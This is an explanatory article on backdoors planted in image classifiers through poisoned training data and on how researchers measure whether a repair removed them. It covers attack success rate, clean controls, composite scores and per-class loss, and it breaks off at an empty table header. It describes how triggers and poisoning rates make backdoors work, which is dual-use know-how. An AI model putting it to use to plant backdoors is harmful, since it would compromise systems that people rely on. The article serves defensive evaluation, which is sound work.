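# Removing backdoors from image classifiers when the trigger is unknown, and measuring whether the removal worked

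## How a backdoor enters an image classifier, and what the repairer has to work with

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "frog", "truck" or "stop sign". A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the network, usually during training. The attacker chooses a target class and a trigger, which is a pattern or transformation that can be applied to a picture. The network classifies ordinary pictures about as well as one without a backdoor, but it returns the target class for any picture that carries the trigger.

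In the earliest demonstration, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) trained a traffic-sign network to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever a small sticker appeared on them. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The term "backdoor" comes from computer security. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, compare a backdoor in a network to malicious code that gives access to anyone who knows a secret password, while the program works normally for everybody else. An engineer can find and delete the malicious code in a program, but a network contains only its weights, often millions of numbers, and the weights that carry the backdoor may also help to recognise ordinary objects such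 as frogs. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who could change the architecture could add a separate trigger detector to a clean network. Since the customer normally specifies the architecture, the attacker has to build the detector into the existing weights instead, and ordinary training on altered data does this well.

### A white square on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all colour photographs 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, gives the settings for a standard attack on this dataset, part of a public benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences under one protocol. The attacker picks some of the training images at random, paints a white 3×3-pixel square (9 of the 1,024 pixels) into the bottom-right corner of each, and changes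 their labels to class 0, "airplane". Whoever trains the network then trains it as usual on the altered and unaltered images together.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error on labelled examples. Suppose one example is a picture of a frog with a white square added and the label "airplane". A network that relies only on the animal's features will keep predicting "frog", which counts as an error. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) explain in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that the usual training procedure emphasizes examples on which the network does badly. The altered images therefore have a large effect on the weights, and because the square is the only feature they share that predicts their label, the network learns to associate it with "airplane".

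The classifier learns the backdoor quickly. Wu and colleagues tracked training under five attacks and found that the error on triggered test images (those to which the evaluator has applied the trigger) fell sharply in the early passes through the data, well before the error on clean images had settled. In those early passes, the altered training images also produced much larger gradients, which the training procedure uses to update the weights. Although there were few altered images, they largely determined the direction of the update.

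The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker altered. The table gives the benchmark's results for the white square at five rates, alongside those for a fainter, full-image trigger (Blended, described below). Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class.

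| Poisoning rate | Altered images | Clean accuracy, white square | ASR, white square | ASR, Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 93.61% | 1.23% | 56.11% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.76% | 50.06% | 93.30% |
| 1% | 500 | 93.14% | 74.73% | 94.88% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 92.64% | 88.74% | 99.62% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.32% | 95.03% | 99.92% |

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports 93.65% accuracy for the same kind of network trained on unaltered CIFAR-10. So an attacker who alters 500 images gets a backdoor that works about three times in four and lowers clean accuracy by half a percentage point, which no customer would notice. A held-out set of ordinary images contains no triggers, so checking accuracy on it cannot reveal the backdoor at any poisoning rate in the table.

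With 50 altered images (top row), the white square barely works. That network is a misleading test of a repair, because a repair that changed no weights could still end with an ASR near 1%.

In their traffic-sign classifier, Gu and colleagues found three groups of units (a unit is one neuron or one convolutional channel) in the last convolutional layer that responded only when the trigger was present. The other units hardly reacted to it. This suggests that a repairer might remove the backdoor by switching off a few units and leaving the rest alone. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) suspect that the separation is this clean only because the triggers were so simple.

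### Other triggers

Researchers usually call the patch attack BadNets, after the paper. Most later attacks change either what the trigger looks like or which training images the attacker alters.

The Blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint second picture over the whole image. If *x* is the image, *k* the pattern and α a number between 0 and 1, the triggered image is α·*k* + (1 − α)·*x*. One of their patterns was a Hello Kitty cartoon, which the benchmark also uses, with α = 0.2. The attacker can train with a faint overlay and attack with a stronger one, because success rises with α. Wu and colleagues also found that a network trained on a faint trigger responded to more visible versions, but one trained on a more visible trigger did not respond well to fainter versions. A backdoored network can therefore respond to a somewhat broader set of triggers than the exact pattern the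 attacker used.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a slight distortion of the image as the trigger. A smooth, fixed warping field shifts existing pixels by small amounts and adds nothing to the picture. Nguyen and Tran's first networks learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself, which made the backdoor easy to detect. They therefore added training images with other, random warps and correct labels, which forced the network to respond to the one chosen warp.

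In two other attacks, the pattern differs from image to image. Nguyen and Tran's Input-Aware attack (*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, 2020) uses a second network to generate a trigger for each image, and trains the classifier to ignore triggers made for other images. On CIFAR-10, the matching trigger worked 99.32% of the time, and the classifier still gave the true class for 88.16% of images with a mismatched trigger. SSBA, from Li and colleagues, uses an encoder network to hide a short string of text in the image as invisible noise. The string stays the same, but the noise depends on the image.

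Input-Aware and SSBA backdoors matter to a repairer because, as Li and colleagues argue, many defences assume a single shared trigger. A search for one pattern that pushes every image into the same class fails if no such pattern exists. These backdoors also matter for measurement, because triggering them takes the attacker's generator or encoder, whereas anyone can paint a white square on a test image.

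All the attacks so far use wrong labels, so a person looking through the training data might spot a frog labelled "airplane". Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. Stamping a patch on real airplanes does not work, because the network can recognise them without learning the patch. When Turner and colleagues tried it, only one class passed 50% attack success, even at 25% poisoning. Their label-consistent attack, LC, first makes the chosen images harder to recognise, for example with a small adversarial perturbation (a change computed to raise a classifier's error), and then adds the patch. The images still look like airplanes to a person, but the network now relies on the patch to classify them.

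The SIG attack, described by Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images of the target class. The network learns the stripes only weakly from each image, so the attacker has to alter many of them. In experiments on handwritten digits, success fell rapidly once less than 20% of the target class was altered. But if too many target images carry the stripes, the network may come to require them and stop recognising the class without them, which would reveal the attack. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, includes a more recent clean-label attack, Narcissus, in its tests. It describes the Narcissus trigger as semantically integrated, in contrast to a patch that sits on top of the picture.

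An attacker using BadNets, Blended, SSBA, LC or SIG only needs to alter the training data. WaNet and Input-Aware require control of the training process, which is realistic when the attacker also supplies the finished network.

### Target classes, poisoning rates and data sets

The white-square example is an all-to-one attack, the kind most tests use, because the classifier labels every triggered image "airplane". In an all-to-all attack, the output depends on the true class, so a repairer has no single target class to look for. Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to read a triggered digit *i* as *i* + 1, and it did so for more than 99% of triggered images. In a source-specific attack, the trigger works only on images from a chosen class, so an evaluator who averages over all classes will underestimate how strongly it affects that class. The stop-sign attack is close to source-specific,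 but Gu and colleagues altered and reported results for only stop signs, so it is unclear whether the same sticker also changed how the classifier read warning signs.

Poisoning rates can be compared across attacks only if they are shares of the same total. The benchmark uses rates from 0.1% to 10% of the whole training set, and Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% of that set are the most common rates in the literature. Barni and colleagues instead give the rate as a share of the target class, and 20% of one class in a balanced ten-class data set is 2% of the whole. Clean-label attacks cannot alter more images than the target class contains, which limits them to 10% of the training set on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

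The same poisoning rate can also have different effects on different data sets. The white square failed on CIFAR-10 at 0.1%, but at that rate on ImageNet-1K, Wu and colleagues measured an ASR of 75.86% for BadNets and 98.59% for Blended. The number of poisoned images presumably explains part of the difference, since 0.1% of ImageNet-1K is more than a thousand images.

Five data sets carry most of the evidence on repair:

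| Data set | Content | Classes | Image size in pixels | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 32×32 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | everyday objects, finer classes | 100 | 32×32 | 50,000 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | resized to 32×32 | 39,209 |
| Tiny ImageNet | a reduced ImageNet | 200 | 64×64 | 100,000 |
| ImageNet-1K | general photographs | 1,000 | varies, usually cropped to 224×224 | over 1 million |

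Most of the evidence comes from easy datasets. Abad and colleagues report that over 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of small greyscale handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K.

### What the repairer holds

The owner of a backdoored network often cannot simply replace it with one trained on clean data. Training a large network takes more computing power than many organisations have, which is why they outsource the training or download a finished network, and a downloaded network rarely comes with its training data. Nguyen and Tran describe the standard case, in which a supplier controls the whole training process and hands over the network as it is. The owner has no training set to search for images containing the trigger, and perhaps a few thousand trusted images, far too few to train a comparable network from scratch.

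Adapting the network to a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor either. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish ones, a common way to reuse a network. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The retraining had left the earlier layers unchanged, including the units that responded to the trigger.

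Repair means changing an already trained network to remove the backdoor while preserving its other behavior. Papers also call this purification, mitigation or removal. The repairer usually has the network's architecture and weights, can change them freely, and has a clean set, which is a small collection of trusted images with correct labels. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the clean set is 5% of the size of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues doubt that owners of downloaded networks can count on having clean images from the original training data.

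The repairer does not have the trigger and does not know whether it is a patch, a warp or something else. The repairer also does not know the target class, the poisoning rate, or whether there is a backdoor at all. The procedure therefore has to be safe to run on a clean network, yet Abad and colleagues found that most papers do not discuss how their defence affects one.

### Repairer and evaluator

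A repairer in this position cannot tell whether the repair worked. Clean accuracy was fine before the repair and may still be fine afterwards, but a procedure that did nothing would also pass that check.

Published tests get around this by adding an evaluator who knows the trigger. The researchers build a backdoored network, or get one from someone else who built it, and confirm that the backdoor works. They give the weights and a clean set to the repair procedure. Then they apply the real trigger to test images and compare the attack success rate before and after the repair. Usually the same people act as both repairer and evaluator.

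A test needs both an evaluator who has the trigger and a repairer who doesn't. Without the evaluator, nobody can measure the backdoor. If the repairer can get the trigger, the task becomes too easy, because they can stamp it on clean images, keep the correct labels, and train the network to ignore it. Success would then be little evidence that an owner who lacks the trigger could remove the backdoor.

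Information can pass between the roles in less obvious ways. Many repair methods have settings, such as how many units to remove, for which the original papers recommend no value. For these, Wu and colleagues looked for values that reproduced the original papers' accuracy and attack success rates, then kept them fixed for the other experiments. This is a sensible way to build a fair benchmark, but measuring attack success requires the trigger, so an owner with only a suspect network and 2,500 clean images could not have chosen the settings this way.

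## Measuring attack success rate when the trigger is known

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images carrying the trigger that the network classifies as the target class. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report an ASR. Only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy.

The attack success rate (ASR) is simple to count, but choosing the wrong test images can shift it by about ten percentage points, more than the differences researchers usually want to detect. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested six repair methods against four backdoors in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%. Every method brought the ASR below 6% on that network.

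### The procedure

For an all-to-one attack, the evaluator does the following:

1. Take test images that nobody used to train or repair the network, together with their true labels.
2. Drop every image whose true class is the target class.
3. Apply the trigger to each remaining image, as the attacker would.
4. Put the triggered images through the network's usual preprocessing (resizing, cropping and rescaling of pixel values) and then through the network.
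5. Count the images for which the network's top answer is the target class, and divide by the number of triggered images.

Write *f* for the network, *T* for the operation that applies the trigger, *t* for the target class, and *S* for the set of test images *x* whose true class is not *t*. Then:

ASR = (number of images *x* in *S* with *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*) ÷ (number of images in *S*)

Step 3 requires a full description of the trigger. *TROJANZOO* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues), a software platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences, describes a trigger by a mask, a pattern and a mixing weight. The mask selects which pixels change, the pattern supplies the new colours, and the weight sets how far each selected pixel's colour shifts towards the pattern. For the white square on CIFAR-10, the mask selects nine pixels in the bottom-right corner, the pattern is white and the weight is 1.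 For the benchmark's Blended attack, the mask selects every pixel, the pattern is a cartoon and the weight is 0.2. A warp such as WaNet doesn't fit this scheme because it moves existing pixels, so the evaluator needs the attacker's warping field.

Step 5 uses only the network's top answer. If a repair cuts the network's confidence in "airplane" from 99% to 51% on every triggered image, the ASR does not change, but a slightly larger cut could reduce it to zero. Pang and colleagues also record the average confidence in the target class over the successful attacks, which would show the drop from 99% to 51%.

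### Why the target class has to go

Suppose the target class is "airplane" and the evaluator is testing a repaired network on CIFAR-10. The test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each class. The evaluator removes the airplanes and adds the white square to the remaining 9,000 images. The network classifies 90 of them as airplanes, so the ASR is 90 ÷ 9,000, or 1.0%.

Now suppose the evaluator forgets to drop the airplanes. The network correctly classifies 940 of the 1,000 triggered airplanes, and each counts as a successful attack. The ASR becomes 1,030 out of 10,000, or 10.3%, although the network is the same and nearly all of the "successes" are right answers.

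The mistake of including target-class images is hard to notice before the repair. If the backdoor works on 95% of the 9,000 other images and the network recognises almost every triggered airplane, including the airplanes gives an attack success rate of about 95.5% instead of 95%. After a good repair, the airplanes account for most of the reported rate. The mistake also makes rates differ between data sets even when the backdoor works equally well, because target-class images contribute roughly their share of the test set, which is about 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

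In a public code notebook that reimplements the BadNets attack of Gu and colleagues, a digit classifier trained on unaltered images showed an "attack success" of 9.95% for class 0 when a trigger was added to the test images. The notebook's author correctly explains that when an image already belongs to the target class, classifying it correctly also counts as a successful attack, so a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score one divided by the number of classes.

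Published definitions of attack success rate (ASR) often don't specify whether to count triggered images that already belong to the target class. Pang and colleagues define ASR as successful trials divided by total trials, and Abad and colleagues define it as backdoor activations divided by triggered inputs. In both cases, a reader has to check the code or its documentation to see whether those images are included.

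BackdoorBench, the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, excludes images from the target class when measuring ASR. In its documentation, *Build Your Own Backdoor Attack* includes a separate step that removes these images from the triggered test set. Min and colleagues used the same software and measured ASRs below 1% on CIFAR-10 networks with 95% clean accuracy. These results confirm the exclusion, since they would be impossible if the test set still included airplanes, the target class.

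By default, BackdoorMBTI, a toolkit for attacks on image, text and audio models, counts target-class images as successes. The example code in its *Getting Started* builds the triggered test set with the class-removal option off, then divides by the total number of test images. Switching the option on may not help because, according to BackdoorMBTI's *Poison Dataset Wrapper*, it removes the classes that do *not* match the target label. Taken literally, that would leave only target-class images, and any decent classifier would have an ASR near 100%. Anyone using the toolkit should check the true labels of the remaining images before relying on the result.

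### How precise the figure is

The 9,000 images are a sample, and another 9,000 would give a slightly different rate. For an observed rate *p* on *n* images, an approximate 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 9,000, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. An evaluator who finds 1.0% for one repair and 1.1% for another has not shown that either is better.

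This formula fails when the count is zero, because it gives a margin of zero. In that case, the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, or 0.03% for 9,000 images. If the true rate were one in 3,000, a run of 9,000 images would still produce no hits about 5% of the time. An ASR of "0.00%" on CIFAR-10 is therefore consistent with a backdoor that works on one image in 3,000.

Smaller test sets give much wider intervals. If only one class is relevant and it has 1,000 test images, ten successful attacks give an interval from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, and no successful attacks give an upper limit of 0.3%.

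These intervals cover only random variation in which test images were drawn, not variation between repeated attacks or repeated repairs. Wu and colleagues report that repeating an attack often changes its success rate considerably, because the attacker randomly picks which training images to alter. Min and colleagues averaged every result over three runs, but an average can hide a run in which the repair failed.

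### All-to-all, source-specific and per-image triggers

For an all-to-all attack, the evaluator replaces the fixed target *t* in the formula with *t*(*y*), the class the attacker wants for images of true class *y*. If the attack shifts every class to the next one, no image already belongs to its target class, so the evaluator keeps all 10,000 test images.

Using the all-to-one formula here would hide the backdoor. In CIFAR-10's numbering, "truck" is the last class and "airplane" the first, so a shift by one place turns "truck" into "airplane". An evaluator who drops the airplanes and counts predictions of "airplane" would find about 1,000 among the remaining 9,000 images, all of them trucks, so even a perfect backdoor would have an ASR of only 11%.

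For a source-specific attack, *S* should contain only images of the class the trigger is meant to work on. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) measures its attacks this way. One of them makes a CIFAR-10 network classify 90% of triggered deer as horses. If an evaluator averaged over all nine non-horse classes, and 1% of the other triggered images were classified as horses, the measured success rate would be (900 + 80) ÷ 9,000, or 10.9%. The images from other classes are still worth testing, but their result should be reported separately because it measures whether the trigger is as selective as the attacker intended.

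For per-image triggers, the evaluator has to run the Input-Aware generator or the SSBA encoder on each test image and apply each trigger only to the image it was made for. An evaluator who reused one Input-Aware trigger on every image would detect almost no backdoor behavior in a backdoored network. The code shown in BackdoorBench's *Build Your Own Backdoor Dataset* passes each image's index to the trigger function along with the image, so the function can fetch the right pattern.

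### The clean control

A network without a backdoor also misclassifies some images as the target class, so even a perfect repair should leave the ASR above zero. To estimate how far above, an evaluator trains a clean control, a network of the same kind with no altered images in its training data, and measures its ASR on the same triggered images.

Min and colleagues did this for each of their settings. The table gives the percentage of triggered images that their clean controls assigned to the target class:

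| Network and data set | Clean accuracy | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.07% | 0.57% | 0.90% | 0.61% | 0.81% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% | 0.77% | 0.80% |
| DenseNet-161, CIFAR-10 | 90.17% | 1.27% | 1.14% | 1.44% | 2.17% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.70% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.04% | not tested |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 73.88% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.05% | not tested |

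Ordinary classification error explains most of the CIFAR-10 figures. The ResNet-18 control gets 4.93% of clean images wrong. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each would receive about 0.55% of the images, close to the 0.57% for BadNets. The less accurate DenseNet-161 has a higher floor. On CIFAR-100 the same calculation predicts 0.2%, well above the measured 0.03% to 0.04%, presumably because the network rarely confuses other objects with the target class.

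The floor to compare against therefore depends on the network and the data. An ASR of 2% after repair would be unremarkable for DenseNet-161 under the LC attack, but more than twice the floor for ResNet-18 and about fifty times the floor on CIFAR-100.

With some triggers, even a clean network assigns so many triggered images to the target class that ASR alone can't show whether a backdoor is present. Eggen and colleagues planted a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished network, then computed a trigger that pushes images of one class towards another. They ran the same triggered images through the network before and after the edit. In one CIFAR-10 test, a backdoored vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches) classified 95% of triggered automobiles as trucks, but the clean version did so for 91%. In a test with ships and a ResNet-18, the rates were 93% for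 the backdoored network and 33% for the clean one. Across all their tests, the rates for clean networks ranged from 0% to 96%.

Their trigger is partly an adversarial perturbation, which can fool even a clean network. A repair that lowered the automobile ASR from 95% to the clean control's 91% would have removed everything the backdoor added, but an evaluator without the control would think it had failed. The evaluator needs to know how far the repaired network's ASR exceeds the clean control's.

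An ASR well below the control also needs an explanation. Min and colleagues' test of the LC attack at a 10% poisoning rate is a likely example. At that rate, the attacker alters every airplane in the training set. The backdoored network's clean accuracy was 85.80%, about eight points lower than under the other three attacks, as one would expect if it no longer recognised most airplanes without the trigger. After a repair that switches off units, the ASR was 0.00% and clean accuracy was 84.72%. A network that rarely predicts "airplane" will have a very low ASR for any trigger, whether or not the repair worked. Clean accuracy for each class would show whether this happened.

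### Robust accuracy

ASR counts only misclassifications into the attacker's target class. If a repaired network classifies a triggered stop sign as a yield sign instead of the attacker's target, a speed-limit sign, ASR improves even though the classification is still wrong. Robust accuracy is the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class, which is the outcome a user wants.

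When images from the target class are excluded, the network classifies each triggered image as the target class, its true class, or some other class. No image can count towards both ASR and robust accuracy, so the two add up to at most 1. The remainder is the share of triggered images classified as some other wrong class.

Suppose the repaired network with 90 hits in 9,000 assigns 8,370 of the remaining triggered images to their true class and 540 to other wrong classes. Its ASR is 1%, its robust accuracy is 93% and the gap is 6%. If the network also gets about 6% of the same images wrong without the trigger, the trigger is doing no visible harm. A different repair might leave the same 90 hits but only 4,500 correct answers. Its ASR would also be 1%, but the gap would be 49%, because the trigger rarely sends images to "airplane" but still stops the network from recognising half of them.

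An evaluator can compute both rates from a single run by comparing each prediction with the image's original label and the attacker's label. The benchmark software stores both labels with each triggered image.

The upper limit of 1 can also be used to check published results. If the ASR and robust accuracy add up to more than 100%, the target class was still in the test set. In the BackdoorMBTI example code, a triggered airplane that the network classifies correctly counts toward both ASR and robust accuracy. For the network with 90 hits and 8,370 correct answers, leaving in the airplanes gives an ASR of 10.3% and a robust accuracy of 93.1%, which add up to 103.4%.

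Wu and colleagues found that the gap was smallest on CIFAR-10, followed by GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the same order as the number of classes (10, 43, 100 and 200). They conclude that more candidate classes make it harder to bring a triggered image back to its correct label. Ordinary error must also contribute, because their network trained on clean Tiny ImageNet data reaches only 57.81% accuracy, so it would misclassify about 42% of the images even with no trigger and no backdoor. But error alone cannot explain the order, because the gap was larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 even though the clean network was more accurate on GTSRB (98.11% against 93.65%). Subtracting the clean network's gap would separate the two effects.

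### Two composite scores

A repair can reduce the ASR at the expense of clean accuracy, which makes repairs awkward to rank. Wu and colleagues use two scores that combine the measurements into one number between 0 and 1. They took the defence effectiveness rate (DER) from an earlier paper on repair and introduced the robust improvement rate (RIR) themselves:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] ÷ 2

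RIR = [max(0, rise in robust accuracy) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] ÷ 2

Each change is the difference between the network's values before and after the repair, expressed as fractions rather than percentages. The max(0, …) terms count a rise in ASR, a drop in robust accuracy, or a gain in clean accuracy as no change.

The table applies both formulas to four invented outcomes. Before the repair, the network has an ASR of 99%, a clean accuracy of 94% and a robust accuracy of 1%.

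| What the repair did | ASR after | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy after | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 94% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Removed the backdoor but damaged the network | 1% | 80% | 79% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Left part of the backdoor, kept the accuracy | 14% | 93% | 80% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Made the network answer "frog" to every image | 0% | 10% | 11% | 0.58 | 0.13 |

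A procedure that changes nothing scores 0.5 on both scales, so only scores above 0.5 indicate an improvement, and 0.5 does not mean "half effective". A procedure that made the backdoor stronger without affecting clean accuracy would also have a DER of 0.5.

The network that answers "frog" to everything is worthless, but its DER of 0.58 is higher than that of the untouched network. For the DER, a point of ASR is worth exactly as much as a point of clean accuracy, so the elimination of a 99% backdoor outweighs the loss of 84 points of accuracy. The RIR puts the frog network far below the untouched one, since a network that ignores its input cannot recover many true labels. (It gets 11% because a ninth of the 9,000 triggered images are frogs.)

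The two middle rows have the same DER, although most owners would prefer one network to the other. One network makes more than three times as many mistakes on ordinary images as it did before the repair. The other performs almost normally on ordinary images but still gives the attacker's answer for one triggered image in seven. The RIR is higher for the network with more of the backdoor left, because it measures recovered labels and does not measure whether the remaining errors go to the target class. Which network is better depends on how much harm a successful attack would do, which neither formula includes.

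DER values are also hard to compare across data sets, because a destructive repair lowers the score less when the starting accuracy is low. On Tiny ImageNet, the clean network starts at about 58% accuracy, so a repair that made the network give one constant, non-target answer would lose only about 57 points. If this repair removed a backdoor with a 99% attack success rate, its DER would be 0.71, compared with 0.58 on CIFAR-10. Even so, Wu and colleagues found that most defences had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three data sets of smaller images, which suggests that the defences do work less well there. On all four data sets, they found high DERs for most defences against BadNets and low ones against Blended.

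Composite scores are useful for sorting hundreds of results, which is how the benchmark uses them. To judge a single repair, the evaluator should report ASR, robust accuracy and clean accuracy separately, each measured before and after the repair.

### Mistakes that distort the figure

The evaluator should add the trigger before resizing, cropping and rescaling the image, because an attacker who sends a picture to a deployed classifier can't control how the classifier's software processes it. The benchmark software follows this order. It can also save the triggered images as ordinary 8-bit image files, which guarantees that their pixel values are ones an attacker could send.

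The order of adding the trigger and preprocessing the image matters most when preprocessing changes the image size. Min and colleagues enlarge CIFAR-100 images from 32 to 224 pixels on a side. A 3×3 patch added before the enlargement becomes 21×21 pixels and covers almost 0.9% of the picture. The same patch added afterwards covers less than 0.02%, and a network trained on the larger version may not react to it.

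Cropping can remove a trigger before the image reaches the network. A common way to preprocess ImageNet photographs is to shrink the shorter side to 256 pixels and keep the central 224×224, which cuts at least 16 pixels from every edge. This would remove a small patch in the corner of the original photograph, so the measured ASR would be close to the clean control's. That ASR would be correct for an attacker who can only submit whole photographs. But the backdoor is still usable if the attacker can place the patch nearer the centre and the network learned to respond to it there. An evaluator who finds a low ASR on the *unrepaired* network should look at a few preprocessed images before drawing conclusions.

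**Reusing training images.** A network fits the images it was trained on better than new ones. In one of Wu and colleagues' LC experiments, a backdoored CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99% of the clean set, which they had drawn from the training data, while networks of the same kind trained normally reach 93.65% on test images. Results on the clean set would therefore look better than results on new images, especially after a repair that trained on those same images with their correct labels. The altered training images are also a poor choice for measuring the backdoor, because the network may have memorised their labels individually. The ASR on those images could be high even if the trigger had little effect on new ones.

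**Changing the trigger's strength.** Min and colleagues trained their Blended backdoor with a mixing weight of 0.1 and tested it with 0.2. This is legitimate, since a real attacker can do the same, but their ASR of 100% before repair applies to the stronger trigger and might have been lower at 0.1. Testing with a fainter trigger than the attacker used is a more serious problem, because the evaluator could credit a repair with removing a backdoor that the test never activated.

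Testing at several trigger strengths avoids having to guess the right one, provided the clean control is also tested at each strength. A very strong overlay covers so much of the image that no network can reliably recognize what is underneath. Robust accuracy then falls whether or not the network has a backdoor, and the ASR may rise or fall depending on which class the overlay resembles.

If an attack was weak to begin with, a repair has little to remove. The white square at 0.1% poisoning is the extreme case, where even a perfect repair could not achieve a DER above 0.51. Milder cases are easier to miss. At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues' SSBA backdoor worked on only 79.98% of triggered images, so it already failed on a fifth of them before any repair.

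An attack's strength can vary even when its name and poisoning rate stay the same. At 1% poisoning on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues measured an ASR of 74.73% for BadNets, and Min and colleagues measured 100%. Both used a 3×3 patch in the lower right corner, but one was plain white and the other a checkerboard, and the networks and training settings also differed. A repair that brought both down to 1% would lower ASR by about 74 points in one case and 99 in the other, although a summary table would list them as the same attack.

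## Measuring what a repair does to clean images

A repair changes weights that the network also uses to classify ordinary images, so it can make the network worse at classifying them. Papers usually report this damage as the change in clean accuracy over the whole test set. Because that figure is an average over classes, it may change very little even when the network becomes much worse at recognising one of them.

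### How the average hides a loss

CIFAR-100 has 100 test images in each of its 100 classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). If a repair makes a network misclassify 52 more images of one class and nothing else changes, accuracy on that class falls by 52 points, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.52 points because the full test set has 10,000 images.

When every class has the same number of test images, a loss of δ points in one of *C* classes lowers overall accuracy by δ ÷ *C* points. A 52-point loss in one class would therefore lower overall accuracy by a noticeable 5.2 points on CIFAR-10, but by only about 0.05 points on ImageNet-1K, which is easy to miss.

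Gains in other classes can hide the loss. If a second CIFAR-100 class gains 52 points, overall accuracy does not change, but the network is much worse for anyone who needs it to recognise the first class.

### Class-wise, worst-class and tail loss

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compare the network's accuracy on each class before and after the repair. Write *A*(*c*) for the accuracy on class *c*. The class-wise loss is:

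*D*(*c*) = max(0, *A*(*c*) before − *A*(*c*) after)

A class that improves has a loss of zero, so its gain cannot offset a loss elsewhere. The worst-class loss is the largest *D*(*c*). The tail loss is the average *D*(*c*) over the 20% of classes with the largest losses (two classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100). On GTSRB, 20% of 43 classes is 8.6, so the ninth-worst class has a weight of 0.6. Neither measure weights classes by their number of test images.

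Here is an invented repair of a CIFAR-10 network:

| Class | Before | After | Change | Class-wise loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 92% | 76% | −16 | 16 |
| automobile | 95% | 97% | +2 | 0 |
| bird | 88% | 90% | +2 | 0 |
| cat | 80% | 85% | +5 | 0 |
| deer | 91% | 92% | +1 | 0 |
| dog | 85% | 81% | −4 | 4 |
| frog | 94% | 96% | +2 | 0 |
| horse | 93% | 94% | +1 | 0 |
| ship | 95% | 97% | +2 | 0 |
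| truck | 94% | 96% | +2 | 0 |

The losses add up to 20 points and the gains to 17, so overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points, from 90.7% to 90.4%. The worst-class loss is 16 points and the tail loss is (16 + 4) ÷ 2, or 10 points.

The tail loss helps compare two repairs that have the same worst-class loss. For example, class losses of 30, 0, 0, 0 and 30, 28, 26, 24 have the same maximum, but the second repair made the network much worse at four classes instead of one.

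### Six repair methods on three data sets

Song and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB with the BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware attacks, all of them all-to-one with class 0 as the target. For each combination of data set and attack, they trained one backdoored network, a ResNet-18 or a close variant, and started every repair method from that network. They ran each method three times, each time with a new clean set 5% the size of the training set. All the methods used the same clean set in a given run.

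The six methods were fine-tuning (further training on clean images), fine-pruning (removing units that clean images barely activate, then fine-tuning), NAD (training the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself), ANP (switching off units that are unusually sensitive to disturbance), I-BAU (training against computed stand-ins for the trigger) and D3 (moving the weights away from their backdoored values). Each method produced several candidate networks, and Song and colleagues kept the one with the highest clean accuracy among those with an ASR of at most 10%. Fine-tuning and NAD never reduced the Input-Aware backdoor's ASR to 10% or less, which left 48 combinations of data set, attack and method.

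The table gives some of the results, averaged over the three runs. Changes and losses are in percentage points.

| Data set | Attack | Repair | ASR after | Overall change | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
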